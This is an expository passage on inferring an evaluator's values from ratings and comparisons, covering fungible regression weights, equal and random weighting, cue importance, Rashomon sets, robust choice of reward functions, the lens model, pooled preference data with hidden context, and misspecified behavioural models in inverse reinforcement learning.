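Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, turned this observation into a way to test a fitted model. Least squares gives the one set of weights with the highest $R^2$, the share of the variance in the ratings that the model accounts for. Waller called other sets of weights *fungible*, or interchangeable, if they all give the same, slightly lower $R^2$, and showed that with three or more cues there are infinitely many such sets.

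To generate such weights, start with the least-squares weights $b$ and their fit $R_b^2$, and choose a slightly lower fit $R_a^2$. Then pick at random a weighting $u$ whose scores have a variance of 1 and don't correlate with the least-squares predictions. The new weights are

$$a = \frac{R_a^2}{R_b^2}\,b + \sqrt{R_a^2\left(1-\frac{R_a^2}{R_b^2}\right)}\;u.$$

The least-squares residual doesn't correlate with any cue, so the scores from $u$ don't correlate with the ratings either. Adding these scores to the least-squares predictions only adds noise, and the square root sets the amount needed to lower the fit to exactly $R_a^2$. Different choices of $u$ give different weights $a$, but the predictions from every such $a$ correlate with the least-squares predictions at $\sqrt{R_a^2/R_b^2}$.

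With two cues, $u$ can point in only one direction or its opposite, so there are two alternatives. In the running example, the best weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0 for length, with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Accepting an $R^2$ only 0.01 lower, at 0.80, allows weights of 0.68 for correctness and 0.23 for length, or of 1.09 and −0.23. The first pair rewards length with a third of the weight on correctness, while the second penalises it.

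A worked example from UCLA has three cues. The aim is to predict the writing scores of 200 pupils from their scores in reading, maths and science. The outcome is a test score and not a judgment, but the arithmetic is the same. Least squares gives standardised weights of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.467. The program then generated 200 alternatives with an $R^2$ of 0.462. Across these, the weight for reading ranged from about 0.15 to 0.35, for maths from 0.22 to 0.41 and for science from 0.11 to 0.30. Any of the three subjects could come out on top:

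| | Reading | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Highest weight for reading | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Highest weight for maths | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Highest weight for science | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The predictions from every alternative correlate at 0.995 with those from least squares.

Even the sign of a weight can be uncertain. *Generate Fungible Regression Weights*, Waller's documentation for his program, gives an example with three cues whose pairwise correlations are 0.56, 0.73 and 0.77. Least squares gives the third cue a weight of 0.10 and the model an $R^2$ of 0.176. If $R^2$ is allowed to fall by 0.01, the third weight can lie anywhere between about −0.09 and 0.27. *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights* (Waller and Jones, 2009) shows how to find the fungible weights most and least like the least-squares weights without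 generating many random sets, and applies the method to a model of executive pay.

This uncertainty is different from sampling error. With 200 pupils, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reading weight runs from about 0.11 to 0.40, which is wider than the fungible range. With 20,000 pupils and the same correlations, the interval would shrink to about 0.24 to 0.27, because the larger sample estimates the best-fitting weight more precisely. The fungible range would stay at 0.15 to 0.35, because it describes how much the weights can change for a given loss of fit.

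Even with plenty of data, weights that fit less well than the best ones are worth considering, because the best-fitting weights may be wrong if the model is incomplete. Suppose the evaluator in the running example also gives a weight of 0.2 to clarity, which the researcher hasn't recorded. Clarity is unrelated to correctness but correlates at 0.2 with length, and the noise is smaller so that the ratings still have a standard deviation of 1. A regression on correctness and length now gives them weights of 0.71 and 0.21, with an $R^2$ of 0.818. The evaluator's real weights on those two cues, 0.9 and 0, give an $R^2$ of only 0.810, so more ratings would make the researcher more confident in the wrong weights.

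### Equal and random weights

The best-known evidence that precise weights often matter little comes from Dawes. In one study the task was to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students some years after admission. The cues were each student's score on a standard admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. When a regression was fitted to half the students, its predictions for the other half correlated at 0.38 with the faculty's ratings. Standardising the three cues and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's.

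The figure for the committee is not very reliable, because changes in the committee's rating scale left only 23 of the 111 students for the comparison. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the figure for equal weights.

*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes a test of whether the judge's weights matter at all. A year earlier, Dawes had argued that models of judges succeed because they apply the judges' weights consistently. For the test, a research assistant scaled every cue so that higher values went with higher outcomes, then drew a weight for each cue from a normal distribution and dropped the sign. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each of several prediction tasks. On average they did about as well as the models of the judges, and Dawes wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong." The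 table gives the correlations with the outcome, taken from his 1979 summary.

| Outcome | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, with Illinois judges | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, with Oregon judges | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
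| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Weights can still matter despite these results. The random models had the right sign on every cue, which is substantial knowledge. Regression did worse than equal weights where it had few cases to learn from, and Dawes attributes this to unstable estimates. He suggests that regression weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they beat equal weights on new cases. The study of neurosis and psychosis had 861 patients and 11 cues, or about 78 patients per cue, and regression easily beat equal weights there.

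Accurate prediction supports a particular weighting only if rival weightings would have predicted worse. If weights drawn at random would also have given a correlation of 0.5, then a correlation of 0.5 is hardly evidence for the weights in the model. The same algebra applies whether the outcome is a student's grades or an evaluator's ratings. In the Oregon ratings, the three cues from the application file predicted how the faculty rated students, but the faculty knew the students and were not going by those cues.

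### Conditions for near-equivalence

Wainer tried to prove that equal weights are almost always good enough. He considered $k$ uncorrelated cues whose best standardised weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and claimed that replacing every weight with 0.5 gives an expected loss of less than $k/96$ of the variance. But the average squared distance from 0.5 over that range is 1/48, so the expected loss is $k/48$, twice his bound, or about 6 per cent of the variance with three cues.

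*Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* (Rozeboom, 1979) identifies a more basic problem with the theorem, which is that its assumptions can hold only for three cues or fewer. When cues are uncorrelated, the squares of their standardised weights add up to the share of variance explained, which can't exceed 1. Four cues with weights spread evenly over Wainer's range would explain 108 per cent of the variance on average.

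Rozeboom then worked out when equal weights really are a good substitute. For typical weights, the squared correlation between the weighted score and the equally weighted score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+\nu^2(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so it measures how unequal the weights are. $\alpha$ measures the internal consistency of the cues. For $m$ standardised cues with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it equals $m\bar r/(1+(m-1)\bar r)$, so it rises with both the number of cues and their average correlation. With 20 cues, an average correlation of 0.2 and a $\nu^2$ of 0.5, the squared correlation is about 0.92.

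The approximation can fail badly when the cues form separate groups. Suppose a form has ten cues for accuracy and ten for style. Cues in the same group correlate at 0.5, and cues in different groups don't correlate. The average correlation is 0.24 and $\alpha$ is 0.86, which suggest the approximation is safe. If an evaluator gives each accuracy cue a weight of 3 and each style cue a weight of 1, $\nu^2$ is 0.25, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.98 with the equally weighted score. The actual correlation is 0.89, because the weights differ between the two uncorrelated groups. If a second evaluator reversed these weights, the two evaluators' scores would correlate at only 0.60.

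Rozeboom still accepted a modest version of Wainer's claim. If there are many cues, they correlate at least moderately and the weights are already roughly right, then rounding the weights to small whole numbers changes almost nothing. He wrote that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort." His objection helps anyone studying an evaluator's rule, because data that make equal weights a poor substitute also reveal the real weights. In the form example, judgments would show quite quickly whether the evaluator puts accuracy or style first, but would reveal far less about how the evaluator weights the ten accuracy cues against one another.

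Different weightings can also produce highly correlated scores but rank the few cases that matter most differently. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree on how to weight stopping an attacker, serious injury and harm to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman, who advised them, weighted the three equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on every count. Dawes adds that any sensible weighting would have led to one of eight bullets, since every other candidate was worse than some alternative. But among those eight, more stopping power meant more harm, so the choice between them depended entirely on the weights.

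### Weight and importance

Even a researcher who knew the best-fitting weights exactly would have to be careful about calling a cue important. Hoffman illustrates this with two cues that correlate with each other at 0.707. The first correlates at 0.4 with the judgments and the second doesn't correlate with them at all. Regression still gives the second a weight of −0.566, alongside 0.800 for the first.

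A cue that cancels an irrelevant part of another cue is called a *suppressor*. Suppose an evaluator likes answers with long explanations and doesn't care how much computer code they contain, but the researcher has recorded only the total length and the length of the code. If explanations and code vary independently and by the same amount, total length correlates with code length at 0.707. The best prediction subtracts code length from total length, which leaves the length of the explanation. This gives code length a negative weight, which improves the prediction but doesn't mean the evaluator dislikes code. Hoffman points out that a suppressor would get the same weight even if the evaluator had never seen it.

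He proposed *relative weights* instead. The relative weight of cue $i$ is

$$\frac{\beta_i r_i}{R^2},$$

where $\beta_i$ is its standardised regression weight and $r_i$ its correlation with the judgments. These weights add up to 1, which makes them easier to compare between judges whose models fit more or less well. In the example $R^2$ is 0.32, so the first cue gets $0.8 \times 0.4/0.32 = 1$ and the suppressor gets 0.

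A relative weight of 0 is right if the evaluator never looked at the suppressor, but wrong if she used it. She might, for example, read the total length and the code length on a form and deliberately subtract one from the other. The data would be the same, and a cue she used in every judgment would have a relative weight of 0. Relative weights also can't always be read as shares, because they can be negative or greater than 1. If the suppressor's correlation with the judgments were 0.1 instead of 0, the relative weights would be about 1.16 and −0.16.

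Relative weights also change with the cases. Suppose an evaluator always computes $2X+Y$ from two standardised cues. If the cues are independent, their relative weights are 0.80 and 0.20. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the relative weights are 0.71 and 0.29, even though the rule is the same. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) therefore argues that the best measure of importance is the raw weight, fitted to the cues in their original units. In an experiment, 14 people judged cases under three patterns of correlation between the cues. Their raw weights didn't change significantly across the patterns, but the standardised weights and the simple correlations did. With so few people, the experiment could have missed small changes in the raw weights.

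Raw weights depend on the units, so a weight of 0.002 per word can't be compared directly with a weight of 0.5 per point of accuracy. Multiplying each weight by the cue's typical variation shows how much the cue matters in a particular set of cases. If answers typically differ by 300 words and by one point of accuracy, the typical effects are 0.6 and 0.5. In a set of answers of nearly equal length, the effect of length would almost vanish, although the rule is the same. A researcher who wants to predict judgments of new cases needs the raw weights, which describe the rule, because the variation may be different there.

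### Reporting all the good models

If many weightings fit almost equally well, a researcher can report what they have in common. Statisticians call the set of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best a *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Unlike fungible weights, which all have exactly the same fit, the models in a Rashomon set can differ in fit within that margin and need not be linear.

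In the running example, the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.19. If the researcher accepts linear models with an error of up to 0.20, the weight on length can range from −0.23 to 0.23 and the weight on correctness from 0.67 to 1.13. A higher weight on length needs a lower weight on correctness to compensate, so the two can't vary freely within those ranges.

*Model class reliance* is the range of how much the models in such a set depend on a cue. For each model, the researcher shuffles the cue among the cases, so that each answer gets another answer's length, for example, and measures how much the error rises. Here, shuffling length changes the error by −0.005 to 0.09, and shuffling correctness raises it by 0.95 to 2.47. The data don't show whether the evaluator rewards, penalises or ignores length, but every good linear model depends far more on correctness.

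The answer depends on the margin, which has no single correct value. A margin of 0.0025 instead of 0.01 would halve the range for the weight on length. The answer also depends on the choice of models, since a set of linear models can't include one that penalises only very long answers. Shuffling is less reliable when cues are strongly correlated, because it creates combinations that rarely occur, such as very short answers with the correctness of very long ones.

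For comparisons, *robust ordinal regression* similarly keeps every scoring rule of a given form that agrees with the evaluator's recorded choices, without choosing a best one. One case is *necessarily* preferred to another if all of these rules score it at least as high, and *possibly* preferred if at least one does.

Suppose an evaluator scores answers by correctness and clarity, each marked out of ten, with weights of $v$ and $1-v$. She prefers an answer with marks of 8 and 3 to one with 5 and 5, so $v$ is above 0.4. She also prefers 4 and 8 to 6 and 2, so $v$ is below 0.75. She must therefore prefer 7 and 4 to 5 and 5, because this requires only that $v$ is above one third. She may or may not prefer 6 and 5 to 5 and 7, because that requires $v$ to be above two thirds. The method usually also allows curved scoring rules, as long as a higher mark never lowers the overall score. A computer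 then checks each pair of answers by finding the smallest and largest difference between their scores under the rules that fit her choices. The basic version assumes that every choice is free of error, so a single careless answer can rule out the true rule.

### Choosing within the feasible set

Reporting a range isn't enough for a developer who has to train a system on one reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose to choose whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case. If $F$ is the feasible set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$, the rule is

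$$\min_x \max_{r \in F} L(r,x).$$

The two answers whose order was left open have marks of 6 and 5 for the first and 5 and 7 for the second. Their scores differ by $3v-2$, which lies between −0.8 and 0.25. A developer who needs a single estimate should use the midpoint, −0.275, which can't be wrong by more than 0.525. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible $v$ could be wrong by up to 1.05.

Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a small simulated road where a person called Alice values three kinds of object. They estimated how strongly she prefers a policy of always moving right to one of always moving left. The true difference in return was 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. They used the midpoint, 0.20, as the estimate, which guaranteed an error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the range could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.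 The estimate was off by only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback had not established which policy Alice prefers.

The worst-case loss is useful in itself because it measures how much the remaining ambiguity matters for a given purpose. Skalse and colleagues had asked only whether all feasible rewards give the same result. Lazzati and Metelli can also identify cases where the results differ too little to matter. If the loss is large, they recommend collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. Oddly, when the developer needs a reward function as the output, the safest choice under their rule may lie outside the feasible set. If the only feasible rewards for some action were 0 and 1, the choice with the smallest worst-case error would be 0.5, which the feedback has already ruled out.

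Minimizing worst-case regret can lead to higher average regret when the worst case is unlikely. Suppose there are ten feasible reward functions and two policies. Under nine of the reward functions, policy A earns 10 and policy B earns 7. Under the tenth, A earns 0 and B earns 7. A's regret is 7 in the worst case and 0.7 on average, while B's is 3 and 2.7. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore selects B, although A is better under nine of the ten reward functions.

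In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the same researchers prefer the average when the only data are demonstrations and the system has to work in a new environment. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return under the average reward function, which the researchers call the *centroid*. In the example, A earns 9 and B earns 7 under the centroid. The developer can therefore compute this one reward function and train on it as usual.

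Averaging over the feasible rewards requires deciding how much each one should count. Lazzati and Metelli show that counting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally favours some policies over others. Suppose one action ends a task and another leads to a further choice between two actions. If all rewards are equally likely, the better of the two later rewards is positive three times out of four, so the action that leads to the choice is more often the best one. Lazzati and Metelli construct other weightings, under which every policy is equally likely to be the one the expert demonstrates.

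That is still an assumption about the evaluator, since the policies may not all be equally likely. The worst-case rule also relies on assumptions. Demonstrations don't fix the unit of reward, so the worst-case regret can grow without bound unless the developer limits the size of the reward. Lazzati and Metelli point out that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. A sensible developer would compute the choice under several limits and several weightings. If they all lead to the same policy, the ambiguity makes little practical difference. Otherwise, the choice depends on assumptions that the evaluator's judgments can't confirm.

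## What the remaining prediction error contains

In the running example, even the correct proxy leaves 19 per cent of the variance in the ratings unexplained, and the proxy that scores by length alone leaves 34 per cent. A researcher who sees only one of these figures can't tell whether the evaluator is inconsistent or the proxy is wrong. A residual can have at least five sources:

- The evaluator is inconsistent and rates the same answer differently on different days.
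- She uses a cue that the researcher hasn't recorded.
- She combines the cues in a way that the model can't express, for example by giving high marks only to answers that are both correct and clear.
- The judgments come from several people who disagree.
- The model assumes the wrong link between what people value and how they judge.

Only the evaluator's inconsistency is noise in the ordinary sense. If a researcher calls the whole residual noise, every wrong prediction counts as the evaluator's mistake, and no judgment can count against the proxy. Someone defending the length proxy could then say that the evaluator rates by length but carelessly. The Bradley–Terry model makes this mistake easy, because a proxy with the wrong cues fits best when its scores lie close together, and close scores imply an erratic evaluator. The researcher may then blame the evaluator for errors that come from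 the proxy.

Some methods mistakenly count everything a fitted model misses as inconsistency. *Error Parsing* (Hall and Oppenheimer, 2015) measures a person's inconsistency as the average gap between her judgments and a linear model fitted to them. In the study, 109 people predicted how many runs baseball pitchers had allowed, once from two cues and once from three. With the third cue, measured inconsistency rose from 0.66 to 2.61 runs, but total error fell from 1.95 to 1.83. If the gaps had been random deviations centred on the model's predictions, they couldn't have cancelled other errors on average, and total error would have been at least 2.61. Part of the measured inconsistency must therefore have come from something else, such as a poorly fitting model.

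### Repeat judgments

The direct way to measure inconsistency is to ask for the same judgments twice. Hoffman did this with four judges. Two rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, and two rated the sociability of 150 people from their scores on eight scales of a personality questionnaire. All four rated the same profiles again several days later. The table gives the results for the two judges of intelligence.

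| | Judge 15 | Judge 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between linear model and ratings | 0.948 | 0.829 |
| Reliability | 0.876 | 0.836 |
| Correlation corrected for unreliability | above 1 | 0.907 |
| Consistent variance left unexplained | none | 17.7% |

The corrected figure estimates the model's correlation with the judge's true score. For Judge 18, $1-0.907^2$ is 0.177, so the model misses 17.7 per cent of the consistent variance. It leaves 31 per cent of the total variance in the ratings unexplained. About 16 points of that come from inconsistency, and the other 15 come from something Judge 18 did on both occasions that a weighted sum of the cues doesn't capture.

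A true correlation can't exceed 1, but the corrected figure for Judge 15 is $0.948/\sqrt{0.876}$, or 1.01. One possible reason is sampling error. With 100 profiles, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reliability is about 0.82 to 0.92, and a reliability of 0.915 would bring the corrected figure down to 0.99. Another is that the judge's rule changed between the two sessions. The two sets of ratings would then agree less, but a model could still predict either set almost perfectly. Overfitting is less likely, because the model's correlation with ratings of a separate sample of profiles was 0.937, which still corrects to just over 1.

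The same test detects the error in the running example's length proxy. Correcting its correlation of 0.81 with the ratings for their unreliability gives 0.90, so the proxy misses 19 per cent of the consistent variance. Carelessness does not explain this, because a careless evaluator would not repeat the same deviations on a second occasion. The error in the proxy with equal weights is harder to detect, since it misses only 5 per cent. An estimate of reliability from 100 repeated answers would typically fall between 0.73 and 0.87, which puts the highest achievable correlation between 0.85 and 0.93, so the proxy's 0.88 could be as good as possible or clearly too low. With 1,000 repeated answers, the highest achievable correlation is between 0.89 and 0.91, and 0.88 is too low.

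This test doesn't detect a stable bias. If the evaluator always adds half a point for a confident tone, she adds it both times, so it becomes part of her true score. A proxy that rewards a confident tone can then reach the ceiling. Telling whether she values a confident tone or is biased toward it requires evidence from outside the ratings. The test can also make a consistent evaluator look unreliable. If she becomes stricter as the day goes on and rates the answers in a new order the second time, her scores will change even though her strictness follows a simple rule.

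### Omitted cues and the wrong form

Judge 18 saw only the nine numbers that went into the model, so an omitted cue is unlikely to explain the 15 points. The judge probably combined the cues in some way other than adding them up.

A weighted sum can leave much of the variance in ratings unexplained even when the evaluator follows a consistent rule. Suppose half of all answers are correct and half are clear, independently of each other, and an evaluator always gives 1 point to answers that are both and 0 to the rest. The best weighted sum explains only two thirds of the variance in her ratings. It predicts −0.25 for answers with neither quality, 0.25 for answers with one and 0.75 for answers with both. These predictions are too high for answers with one quality and too low for all the others, and this pattern would recur in every new sample.

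Evaluators may also believe that they use a more complicated rule than the data support. Psychologist D in Hoffman's paper said that when he rated sociability, some scales mattered only in pairs and scores near the average hardly counted. Hoffman modelled this description with two products of scales and a transformation that gave extreme scores more influence. The model correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. This doesn't prove that D added up the scales, because a weighted sum can imitate many rules in which a higher score on a scale always pushes the rating the same way. The 17 per cent of variance that the sum left unexplained could be inconsistency in D's ratings or a pattern that Hoffman's model of his description missed.

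### When the outcome is known

If the researcher later learns the truth about each case, the residual can be compared with it. Psychologists do this with the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik developed for the study of perception. It uses two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the judgments and one to predict the actual outcomes. The judge's accuracy then follows from the *lens model equation*:

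$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $r_a$, the judge's *achievement*, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgments and the predictions of the judge's regression.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of their own regression.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and shows how well the judge's weights match the best ones.
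- $C$ is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Suppose a doctor estimates the severity of an illness from a chart, with $R_e$ and $R_s$ both at 0.8 and $G$ at 1. If $C$ is 0, her achievement is 0.64. If she also notices each patient's pallor, a valid sign that isn't on the chart, $C$ might be 0.5, which would raise her achievement to 0.82.

If the judge's residual were pure noise, $C$ would be zero apart from chance. A positive $C$ means that the judge's ratings tended to exceed her model's predictions in the same cases where the outcome exceeded the predictions of its own model. She must have used a valid cue that the researcher left out, or combined the recorded cues in a non-linear way that suits the task. But the residual can be systematic even when $C$ is zero. For example, a doctor might consistently give higher ratings to patients with neat handwriting, which is unrelated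 to their illness.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, $G$ was 0.81, $R_e$ was 0.79, $R_s$ was 0.80 and $C$ was 0.05. (Putting these averages into the equation gives 0.53 rather than 0.55 because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.) An $R_s$ of 0.80 means the linear model leaves 36 per cent of the variance in the judgments unexplained. Karelaia and Hogarth call $R_s$ "response consistency", but a perfectly consistent judge with a non-linear rule could also have a low $R_s$.

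$C$ averaged 0.05 overall, but 0.03 when researchers supplied the cues and 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that judges in the second group relied on information missing from the researchers' models. The overall average may be too low, because many experimental papers didn't report $C$ and their meta-analysis counted the unreported values as zero. Still, the residual seems to contain more error than knowledge, since replacing the judges with linear models of themselves would have raised the average correlation with the outcome from 0.55 to 0.64.

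### Evaluators who disagree

AI developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model. Suppose 60 per cent of evaluators prefer answer A by 1 unit, 40 per cent prefer answer B by 5 units, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. But if a unit means the same for everyone, B is better on average by $0.4\times5-0.6\times1=1.4$. The model describes an evaluator who slightly prefers A and chooses erratically, which is not true of anyone in the group.

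Mistakes would change the result. If each evaluator chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, those who prefer A would choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who prefer B would almost always choose B. A would win 44 per cent of the comparisons, and the pooled model would correctly put B ahead, but by only 0.24 instead of 1.4.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects the judgments but isn't an input to the model, including who the evaluator is, which instructions she followed and what she could see. In the paper's example, a company asks students whether its college admissions assistant should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer to read something else, so the assistant learns to leave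 out information that the low-income students badly need.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the pooled model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third. If an answer D is added to the example, and the majority ranks the answers A, B, D while the minority ranks them B, D, A, then A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40 per cent against A and all of its comparisons with D, for an average of 70 per cent. B is now ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The majority could put A back on top by pretending to prefer D to B, which would cut B's average to 40 per cent. They point out that this gives evaluators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

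Pooling gives the right ranking if the disagreement about each answer has the same spread and shape and is independent between answers. It may fail when people agree about most answers and are deeply divided over a few. More comparisons don't help, because the minority would make the same choices if it preferred B by only 1 unit instead of 5, but A would then be better on average by 0.2. Regression on ratings recovers the average if people use the scale in the same way. The average may not be the right target, though, since it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme views.

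A developer can estimate how much hidden context there is. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They then divide the variance of the answers' average scores by that variance plus the typical variance within an answer's distribution. This ratio, $r^2$, estimates the share of variation that the text of the answers explains, and $1-r^2$ estimates the share due to hidden context. They tested this on a public dataset in which some evaluators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With a normal distribution for each answer, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. With a different type of distribution, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The values depend on the type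 of distribution, but $r^2$ was lowest for the combined data in both cases.

On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness data. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its distribution instead of the middle penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other. This reduced the rate to 13 per cent in the better version.

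Later work gives more reasons not to treat disagreement as small random errors around a shared opinion. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that evaluators' scores often form clusters or opposite poles. It describes a reward model that predicts distributions with several peaks more often where people disagree more. *MixDPO* (2026) adds that people differ in how strongly they hold a preference, which most methods for diverse preferences ignore.

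Small panels make it hard to tell disagreement from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or neither, and acknowledges that a 2–1 split may reflect a real difference in standards or one person's misreading. If three people share one opinion on a yes-or-no question but each makes a mistake one time in five, they split 2–1 in 48 per cent of cases. They split equally often if they never make mistakes but come from a population divided 80 to 20. Asking each person again would separate the two explanations, because the people who make mistakes would contradict themselves 32 per cent of the time and the others never would.

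Such analysis requires a record of who made each judgment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, at first contained only mean scores, with individual ratings added later.

### A wrong model of how judgments arise

To infer what someone values from her choices, a researcher needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed link between the two. The Bradley–Terry formula is one such model. Its counterpart for choices among several actions is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which an action's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is its expected return and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in such a model leave the inferred reward function usable, given unlimited records of a person's decisions.

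| Researcher's assumption | What is actually true | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational choices at one temperature | The temperature is different but the same in all situations | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational choices at one temperature | The noise has another form, but the best action is always the likeliest | The best policies |
| She always chooses the best action | She sometimes doesn't | No guarantee |
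| A discount factor, or probabilities of what follows each action | Slightly different values | No guarantee |

Getting the temperature wrong by the same factor in every situation is harmless because it only changes the unit of reward. Noise that varies between situations is a bigger problem. Suppose the best action is better than the alternative by 1 unit in each of two situations, but the evaluator's temperature is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. A researcher who assumes a temperature of 1 in both will infer differences of 1 and 0.5. Both have the right sign, so the researcher will still identify the best policy. But the researcher will wrongly conclude that a mistake in the first situation is twice as bad as one in the second, which matters if a system can't avoid both.

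A wrong discount factor can distort the reward much more. Suppose the evaluator's discount factor is 0.99, and she is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward after 100 steps. The later reward must be worth 2.73 to her when it arrives, but a researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 will infer 7.54. If the researcher trains a system with the same wrong factor in the same environment, the two errors cancel and the system chooses as she would. If a shortcut then reduces the delay to 50 steps, the later reward has a present value of 1.65 to her but 2.75 to the system, so the system would turn down an immediate reward of 2 that she would take.

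Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can do serious harm, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank policies the same way, to 1. They prove that however small the error is, a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed. At 0.5, two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

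They also prove that no behavioural model in which choices change smoothly with the reward can guarantee a good result when observed behaviour differs slightly from the model. The problem arises when preferences are weak. If one action is better than another by 0.02 units, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it 50.5 per cent of the time. If some other influence lowered that to 49.5 per cent, we would infer that the action was worse by 0.02 units.

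These are worst-case results, and researchers disagree about how much they matter in practice. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, so better models reliably help. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Two functions can be very close by that measure but rank policies in opposite orders.

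Realistic errors can matter. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as large as the distant one. In these simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality impaired the inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

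This kind of error is hard to find because the wrong reward may explain the short-sighted person's choices perfectly and leave no residual. The researcher also can't simply learn the behavioural model from the same choices. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring the simplest combined explanation of reward and behaviour doesn't rule out absurd answers. For example, someone who wants short answers and always picks the wrong one makes the same choices as someone who wants long answers and always picks correctly. The researcher needs outside evidence, such as what the evaluator knew or how far ahead she looked.

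### Checking the residual

The analysis should start with repeated judgments, because without them nobody knows how much of the remaining error can be explained. For comparisons, repeats give only a range for the highest accuracy a proxy could reach. Suppose an evaluator makes the same choice in 82 per cent of repeated pairs. If she is equally reliable on every pair, she picks her usual favourite 90 per cent of the time, and a perfect proxy would predict 90 per cent of her choices. If she is certain about 64 per cent of the pairs and guesses on the rest, a perfect proxy would predict only 82 per cent.

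*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices reflect stable preferences and others reflect no preference. Repeated comparisons should swap the order of the two answers, because an evaluator with no preference who always picks the answer on the left would otherwise look perfectly reliable.

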